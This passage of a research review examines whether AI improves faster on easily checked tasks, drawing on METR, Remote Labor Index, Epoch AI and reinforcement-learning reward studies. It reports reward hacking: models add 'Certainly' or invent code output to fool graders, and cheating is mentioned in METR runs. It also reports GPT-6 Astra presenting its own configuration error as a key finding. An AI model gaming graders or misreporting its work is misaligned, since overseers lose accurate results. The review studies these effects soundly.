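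The timing is also ambiguous because, within a few months, companies expanded reinforcement learning, began using far more computing on each answer, and had models write out long reasoning. The last two changes could help with any problem that benefits from extra thought, whether or not a program can check the answer.

### Messy tasks in METR's suite

Comparing tasks within one suite avoids some of the trouble with units, because the same people timed the tasks and the same AI agents attempted them. In its original 2025 research on time horizons, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as involving a novel situation, using up a limited resource or requiring real-time coordination. A task's messiness score was the number of these properties it had.

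AI agents did worse on messy tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each additional property that made a task messy was associated with a success rate about 8% below the prediction. But success rates did not rise more slowly on messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

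This is one of the few direct comparisons of rates, and it goes against the idea that AI progress is confined to tidy problems. Equal gains in percentage points could even mean slightly faster progress on the messy half, which had lower scores. In a hypothetical case, a rise from 10% to 50% on messy tasks would multiply the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 40% to 80% on tidy tasks would multiply them by six.

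Messiness only partly overlaps with being hard to check. Unclear feedback makes a task both messy and hard to check, but a limited budget or a live opponent makes it messy without making the result harder to judge. A program graded every task, and none was very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

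### Does cheap checking predict success?

In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to find out which properties make a task unusually easy for AI. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 in the environment of each of METR's longer tasks, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. Several were about checking, such as whether the agent could find out its exact score with little effort and as often as it liked, and whether it could at least build a good substitute for the score. Other factors included whether the task resembled common training material and whether known approaches were enough to solve it.

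Short tasks are easier than long ones, so raw success rates would mostly reflect length. The researcher removed that effect with a residual:

residual = success rate predicted from the task's length − actual success rate

A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed on 50% of its attempts at a two-hour task. If it succeeds on 80%, the residual is 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30, and the task is easier for AI than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the residuals of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), then compared tasks with and without a given factor.

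The three factors that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, the only factor to reach significance in the expected direction was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That factor was barely significant, and on only one of three measures of the effect. Easy checking did not clearly predict success. Neither did the combination of easy checking, software work and no need for new ideas, which is the type of project to which Greenblatt assigned a horizon 20 times longer.

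The intervals around these estimates were wide. The researcher drew many random samples from the tasks, recalculated the effects for each one and reported the range that contained the middle 90% of the results. Because all the hypotheses were about effects in one direction, an effect counted as significant if the lower end of its range was above zero. If 25 factors have no effect, about one will pass this test by chance, so the researcher also reported wider intervals that account for the number of factors. These are wide enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

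METR's suite is also a poor place to look for an effect of verifiability, because it contains only tasks that a program can grade. The damage from such a restricted range is possible to estimate. If two quantities have a correlation of r across all work, and a sample contains only a fraction u of the usual spread in one of them, the correlation in the sample will be about

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

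Suppose verifiability and AI success correlate at 0.5 across all the tasks people do for work, and a benchmark suite covers a fifth of the spread in verifiability found across those tasks. The correlation within the suite would be about 0.11. With 150 tasks, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction, so a study of that size would fail to detect the correlation more often than not.

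The restriction is less severe for the agent's ability to check its own work. On some tasks in the suite the agent can run a scoring tool, and on others it has to guess how it is doing. The study is therefore weak evidence against the claim that checking while working makes a large difference, at least among tasks of this kind. Cheating may have distorted this comparison, because an attempt in which the model cheats scores zero. If models cheat more when they can see how the scoring works, the penalty would fall mostly on the tasks that are easiest to check.

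GPT-5.4's ratings are another weak point. The researcher found them reasonable in limited spot checks, but some factors were vaguely defined, and yes-or-no answers discard a lot of information. The researcher still believes that AI systems are much stronger at some tasks than others. The researcher's best guess is that these systems do well when a task is close to their training material or when they can improve a solution in small steps, and that several overlapping causes make the pattern hard to capture with simple ratings.

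The study also tests levels of performance rather than the rates of improvement that the thesis is about. Because all four models came out within a few months of one another, their residuals can't show whether hard-to-check tasks had been catching up or falling behind.

### Freelance projects judged by people

None of these comparisons includes work that needs a human judge. The best repeated measurement of such work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. It contains 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelancing, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is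 the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and that in the July 2026 update GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, attributes the difference to US export controls, which had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The final figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240.

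Chance can't explain a rise from 6 projects to 38, and people judged the work throughout. But the agents' working conditions changed a lot. The July models ran in stronger software and had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. Each agent also worked with a critic, a second AI agent that inspected the product as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better conditions.

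The critic gives an agent something like a test suite for work that has none, so part of the gain may have come from making the projects easier to check. That would fit the causal view. But a critic, like the other changes in conditions, can raise the level of performance once without changing the rate of improvement.

These scores can't be meaningfully converted into a doubling time to compare with software, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on these projects doesn't fall as the time a person needs rises. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Forcing the scores into METR's formula anyway, with its usual β of 0.6, would give a doubling time of two to three months, near the fast end of the range METR found for software, mathematics and science questions.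 A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year is fast by most standards and hard to reconcile with the idea that AI barely improves without an automated grader, but it doesn't show whether software improved faster still.

The projects also vary in how easy they are to check. Programs can test parts of a web application or a data analysis, but they can't test whether an advertisement builds trust in a tree-care company. The headline score combines all the projects, so its rise could have come mainly from the ones that are easier to check.

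### What happens when the grader changes

Because human evaluation is expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people had passed. But the judge passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%.

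In one bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating such programs. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly exaggerated the differences between them.

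A series that switched from people to this judge would therefore have overstated progress. The rise from 3.3% for the older models to 17.9% for GPT-5.5 looks like a fivefold improvement, but human evaluators saw a little less than a doubling. Comparing rates of progress with scores on hard-to-check work requires knowing who graded the work at each date.

In GDPval's original design, professionals compared an AI system's work with another professional's without knowing which was which. *GDPval* (2025) also came with an automated grader, which agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the benchmark with Google's Gemini as the judge. Gemini agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra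 contain no GDPval score.

Adding the Gemini verdicts to the original ones would produce a trend of unknown accuracy. If Gemini's errors are random and equally common in both directions, 72% agreement would make a true gain of 30 points look like about 13. If Gemini tends to overrate polished work, as the Center for AI Safety's judge seems to, the trend would overstate the gain instead.

### Votes and preferences

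Chatbot Arena has a long record of human judgments and ranks models separately in categories such as coding and creative writing. Its ratings do have a definite unit. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected chance of winning a vote between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time in any category. Equal leads don't mean equal improvements in quality, though, because voters may find some kinds of work harder to judge. Suppose a new model writes better answers than an old one 90% of the time in both coding and creative writing. If voters always recognise the better code, the new model will lead by 382 points in coding. If they vote at random on 40% of the stories, it will win 74% of the votes in creative writing and lead by only 182 points. Progress in writing would appear about half as fast only because voters judged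 stories less reliably.

The graders are whoever visits the site, so they and their questions also change constantly. Ratings by category are useful for finding out which current model people prefer, but much less useful for comparing how fast AI improves in different categories.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested AI systems on its employees' real tasks since February 2026. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly testing AI on them. The systems failed every task in that first attempt. Epoch AI ran another test in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. By November, the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still did not meet the standard for employees.

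The number of finished tasks didn't change in nine months, but the October scores show that this count can miss a lot of partial success. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that they would have rejected or revised every piece of the work if a person had submitted it, even though Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. There is no such percentage for February, and the tasks were different, so the series doesn't yet give a rate of progress.

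The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The gap between the two kinds of task fits the usual picture of AI's strengths, but it is again a difference in how well the models perform, not in how fast they improve.

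One task, making a basic chart, left the October set because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in as a twelfth with a score of 100%, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. An organisation that removes each task once AI has mastered it could report mediocre scores for years while handing more and more of its work to AI.

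## Studies that could separate the explanations

All the explanations fit the evidence so far, because nearly all of it comes from tasks that somebody chose to benchmark and a program could grade. They make different predictions about tasks picked at random and about what would happen if someone changed how a task is checked.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
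|---|---|---|
| Verifiability speeds progress | Among tasks nobody has benchmarked, AI improves faster at the easily checked ones | Equal rates for easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks |
| Selection produces the pattern | Verifiability predicts which tasks have benchmarks, but not how fast AI improves at a random sample of tasks | A clear difference in rates in a random sample |
| Developers' effort produces the pattern | Among equally verifiable tasks, AI improves faster at the ones developers train for | Equal rates for training targets and other tasks |
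| Poor recording produces the pattern | The gap shrinks when graders count partial progress and make fewer errors | A gap that stays the same under better scoring |

The first half of the selection prediction is already fairly likely to be true, since Bercovich tells benchmark builders to reject any task whose grading is subjective, such as making a game more fun. It is not yet known whether rates of improvement differ between easily checked and hard-to-check tasks in a random sample.

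Most of these explanations can be true together. Selection could exaggerate a real difference in rates, and developers' effort could add to it. Only the extreme versions exclude each other, since a random sample can't both show a difference and show none. The more of the gap poor recording explains, the less is left for the other explanations. Suppose AI seems to gain 12 points a year on easily checked tasks and 4 on the rest, and better scoring raises the second figure to 9. Poor recording then explains five points of the eight-point gap, leaving three for verifiability and effort.

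A task without a benchmark may still be a training target. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that Meta records its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train agents, and that startups build virtual offices with an email inbox for the same purpose. Testing the effort explanation therefore requires developers to disclose what they train for, even if only as a count of training tasks per occupation. If easy checking speeds progress mainly by attracting benchmarks and the effort that follows them, a study limited to unbenchmarked tasks will also miss most of the effect. A good study would include both benchmarked and unbenchmarked tasks and report their results separately.

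### A random sample of real work

The first design measures rates directly:

1. Researchers draw several hundred tasks at random from a record of real work, such as the O*NET job catalogue, without considering whether AI can do them.
2. People rate each task's verifiability before any AI system attempts it.
3. Models released over several years attempt every task with the same tools and time limit.
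4. Experts compare the results without knowing which model produced which, and note partial progress. Other experts repeat some of the comparisons.
5. Researchers test whether success rises faster on the easily checked tasks.

The last step could use an equation like the one for time horizons:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α + δR + γV + θVR

Here p is the chance of success, R is the model's release date in years, and V is 1 for easily checked tasks and 0 for the others. The term γ accounts for any difference in where the two groups start, and θ measures how much faster the easily checked group improves. If the verifiability thesis is right, θ should be above zero. For example, if δ is 0.22 and θ is 0.25, the odds of success grow 1.25-fold a year on hard-to-check tasks and 1.6-fold on easily checked ones. Two groups that both start at 60% would reach 65% and 71% a year later.

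The repeated comparisons in step 4 show how often experts make mistakes, so researchers can correct for noisier grading of the hard-to-check work.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, come closest to this design. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks and had each one answered by five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

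The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Gains from newer models were broadly similar across job families, with a few exceptions. The success rate across all the models was 55.6% in computing and mathematical jobs, 56.0% in management and 49.8% in legal work. If verifiability had a large effect on this kind of work, computing should have pulled ahead of the other fields, but it doesn't seem to have.

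This is some evidence against the thesis, but the study didn't set out to test it. Every job family contains both easily checked and hard-to-check tasks. Each model gave a single written answer of at most 700 words, so it couldn't run tests and fix its mistakes, which Greenblatt considers the most important mechanism. GPT-5 wrote the examples, and each had to contain everything needed to answer it, which excludes work that depends on files or on conversations with colleagues. The sample also wasn't random, because GPT-4 had first removed about 37% of O*NET's tasks, those for which it estimated that a language model would save less than 10% of the time they take.

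A researcher could do a first version of the missing analysis inexpensively by matching Tomei and Klein Teeselink's verification scores to Mertens and colleagues' ratings, after having people recheck a sample of the scores. If the ratings were split by verification score into halves of about 30,000 each, with release dates spread evenly over the period, chance would typically shift the difference in yearly gains between the halves by about 0.6 points. The analysis could then usually detect a difference of 2 points a year. The difference would have to be somewhat larger if models vary erratically in what they are good at.

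The comparison should use success rates because doubling times can mislead here. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can handle doubled every 2.7 months, which seems far faster than METR's original estimate of seven months. But success rates fall only a quarter as steeply with task length in their data as in METR's. With METR's slope, the same rise in success rates would mean that task length doubled every 11 months.

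The weak point of this design is that outsiders can't run old models on new tasks once companies retire them. Even Mertens and colleagues' large pool of models covers little more than two years. Models with published weights remain available, but they usually perform worse than the best ones. Researchers could avoid the problem by drawing the tasks now, keeping them secret and storing each new model's answers when it comes out. Experts could then grade several years of answers at the same time, so their standards wouldn't drift.

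### Training runs that differ only in the reward

The second design tests whether a better check makes a model learn faster:

1. Researchers choose a kind of task that has a thorough check, so they can always find out how good an answer really is.
2. They train several copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same amount of computing.
3. Only the reward differs. One copy learns from the thorough check, one from a weak test suite, one from an AI judge and one from random rewards.
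4. At several points in training, every copy attempts new tasks, some of them unlike the training tasks. People grade the results without knowing which copy produced them.

Zhang (2026) carried out most of this on a small scale in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using coding models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Copies of each model trained on the same 250 Python exercises. Half the copies learned from the original tests, about 3 per exercise, and half from a replacement set with about 105 per exercise. The main model had five 400-step training runs with each set of tests.

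The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, and about half of the programs they wrongly accepted had real bugs. Yet on new exercises, the copies trained with the thorough tests did only 0.20 points better. The upper limit for the difference was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest negligible difference. Two other families of models gave similar results. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before this training, and training with the weak tests didn't make those programs more common.

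A test suite more than 30 times as large therefore produced almost no improvement, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the causal view. But the models were tiny, the training runs were short, the exercises were simple, and a program did the final grading. A stronger model might learn to find the gaps in a weak suite.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately made the reward less accurate. Each time a model practised a Python exercise, the grader had a fixed chance of reversing all its test verdicts for all attempts. At rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within 1 point of one trained on accurate rewards, and at 30% it scored about 2 points lower. These estimates are imprecise, with the interval at 20% running from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

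They also replaced the tests with AI judges, which made a much larger difference. The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.900 after training on real tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 0.871, or 93% of the gain from real tests, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to only 0.704, or 53%. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differ in both the number and kinds of errors they make.

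The kind of error also matters when errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flipped test verdicts at various rates, kept everything else fixed and repeated each setting five times. Gupta and Joshi compare two of its settings where the grader's accuracy, J, was 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of new problems when the grader mostly rejected good programs and 14.6% when it mostly accepted bad ones. With a perfect grader, it solved 20.8%.

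Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors that follow a pattern. Rejecting correct answers written in one common format only delayed learning, because the model stopped using that format. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" made progress stall early, since a model can add the word and still do the sum. The "python" loophole did far more harm because the model began to write code and invent the output. The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

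The size of verifiability's effect may depend on the kind of errors judges make in hard-to-check fields. If legal experts disagree mostly at random, a model can probably still learn from their verdicts, though more slowly. But if an AI judge of legal work rewards confident wording, training could make the model worse. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a model worse than it started, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

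Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, asked whether a model needs an automated checker. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using mathematics problems for some copies and open-ended requests for others. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer.

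| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Replacing the checking program with a reward model made little difference to the mathematics score. The experiment's largest gain was in conversation, the hardest of the three tasks to check, and it came without any automated checker. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning works only on tasks a program can mark.

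The result is easier to reconcile with the causal view because the reward model's makers had trained it on a large collection of human preferences, so people had already done the checking. An AI judge also scored the conversations. When Yin and colleagues switched to another judge, the best score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, although the rejudged models stayed in largely the same order.

Mathematics scores can also be similar because the reward hardly matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, and one possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. The design therefore includes a copy with random rewards, and it should also use several model families. Of the 46 studies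 in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

People have graded a few models trained on hard-to-check work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model to grade each plan against a list of requirements taken from a published paper. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plan to the untrained model's for 70% of the research goals. The result shows that training can improve hard-to-check work, at least once someone has written a checklist for it. But this comparison doesn't show how much more a better reward would have achieved.

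Other human evaluations are smaller. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-experts preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is closer to what the design needs because it compared two closely matched trained models, but it used only 30 pairs of reports. If one model's report were truly better 60% of the time, a test with 30 pairs would detect this less than one time in five.

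These experiments also leave out cost. They vary the reward's reliability or source, but supply as much reward as training needs. Much of the causal view rests on the idea that cheap checking allows more practice, so one set of runs should have a fixed grading budget. With $10,000, a developer can buy a million checks at one cent each or 200 expert verdicts at $50 each. If a model trained on the 200 verdicts improved nearly as much as one trained on the million cheap checks, the cost of checking would matter much less than most people think.

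The design's main weakness is that skills transfer between tasks. Yin and colleagues' mathematics problems contained almost no programming, yet training on them raised the programming score by 24 points. If leading models transfer skills this well, they could still improve quickly in a field with no good checker by training on other tasks. A large effect of reward quality on the trained tasks would then exaggerate how much a field's own verifiability matters. If skills transfer poorly, an experiment on degraded programming rewards may reveal little about legal work, which is hard to check for different reasons. Testing every copy on unfamiliar tasks helps measure transfer in small models, but it can't show how much occurs in the largest ones.

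### Fields that gained an automated checker

The third design looks for places where verifiability changed while the work stayed much the same:

1. Researchers find fields in which developers gained a usable automated checker at a known date, and similar fields in which they didn't.
2. Models from before and after that date attempt the same tasks in both groups of fields.
3. People grade all the results. If the new checker graded the later ones, a change in grading could look like a change in progress.
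4. Researchers work out how much the yearly gain changed in each group and subtract one change from the other.

Suppose AI was gaining 6 points a year in the first group before the checker arrived and 12 points a year afterwards. In the comparison group, the gain rose from 5 points a year to 8 over the same period. Progress sped up by 6 points a year in the first group and 3 in the comparison group, so the estimated effect of the checker is 3 points a year, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give 6.

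The date has to be when developers could train with the checker, which may be years after its invention. Mathematics is a difficult case because the change had no clear date, even though Lean can now check proofs. Formal statements can also be faulty. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

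A more serious difficulty is that people build checkers where they already expect progress. Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that whether AI displaces workers depends partly on whether the wages saved cover the cost of building a training environment. A company that makes this calculation will prefer valuable fields where its models are already close to useful. If those fields would have sped up anyway, the design would overstate the checker's effect.

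Researchers can look for warning signs, such as a field that was already accelerating before its checker arrived. They can also look for checkers built for reasons unrelated to AI, such as software that a tax authority publishes to catch errors in returns. The best solution would be for a funder to choose 20 fields that lack a checker and draw lots to decide which ten get one first, so that expectations of progress couldn't influence which fields were picked. If developers then moved staff and computing to those ten fields, the extra effort would be a mediator and would count as part of the effect.

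Even with a lottery, practice in the ten winning fields might also improve models in the other ten. The difference between the groups would then understate the benefit of having checkers.

### How much data is enough?

METR's gap of 9.6 points a year between test scores and merge scores, with its standard error of 5.5, gives some idea of the numbers involved. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be 2.8 times the standard error. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 allows for bad luck. The calculation is then:

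standard error needed = 9.6 / (1.96 + 0.84) ≈ 3.4

data needed = (5.5 / 3.4)² ≈ 2.6 times as much

METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. If the true gap was 9.6 points a year, that study had only about a 41% chance of finding it statistically significant, so a new study would need about 760 patches.

Detecting a gap half as large would quadruple the data needed, to about 3,000 patches. The original patches came from 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. A study 2.6 times as large would need about 245 issues, but one that could detect half the gap would need about 975, more than the benchmark contains. Researchers could have each model attempt the same issues several times, but repeated attempts at one issue add less information than attempts at new ones.

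More patches also can't make up for having only five models. Some models write unusually good code for their test scores and others unusually bad code, as GPT-5 did, so individual models scatter around any trend. If σ is the standard deviation of that scatter and k is how many times as many patches the new study has, the standard error of the difference in rates is roughly

√( 5.5² / k + σ² / D )

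where D adds up the squared distances, in years, between each model's release date and the average date. For the five models in the study, D is about 1. If σ is 5 points, the standard error can never fall below 5 points a year, even with a million patches, and detecting the gap requires 3.4.

Using models from a longer period helps much more. With five models released at even intervals over three years, D would be about 5.6. Spreading the release dates also reduces the error from the patches, so the standard error would fall to about 3.1 with no more patches than METR used. However, early models would fail nearly every task, and recent ones might pass nearly every test. Test scores and merge scores can't differ much when both are close to zero, and test scores can't keep rising once they approach 100%, so the measured gap could widen or narrow for reasons unrelated to verifiability. The study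 would need tasks ranging from very easy to very hard, so that every model passes some and fails others.
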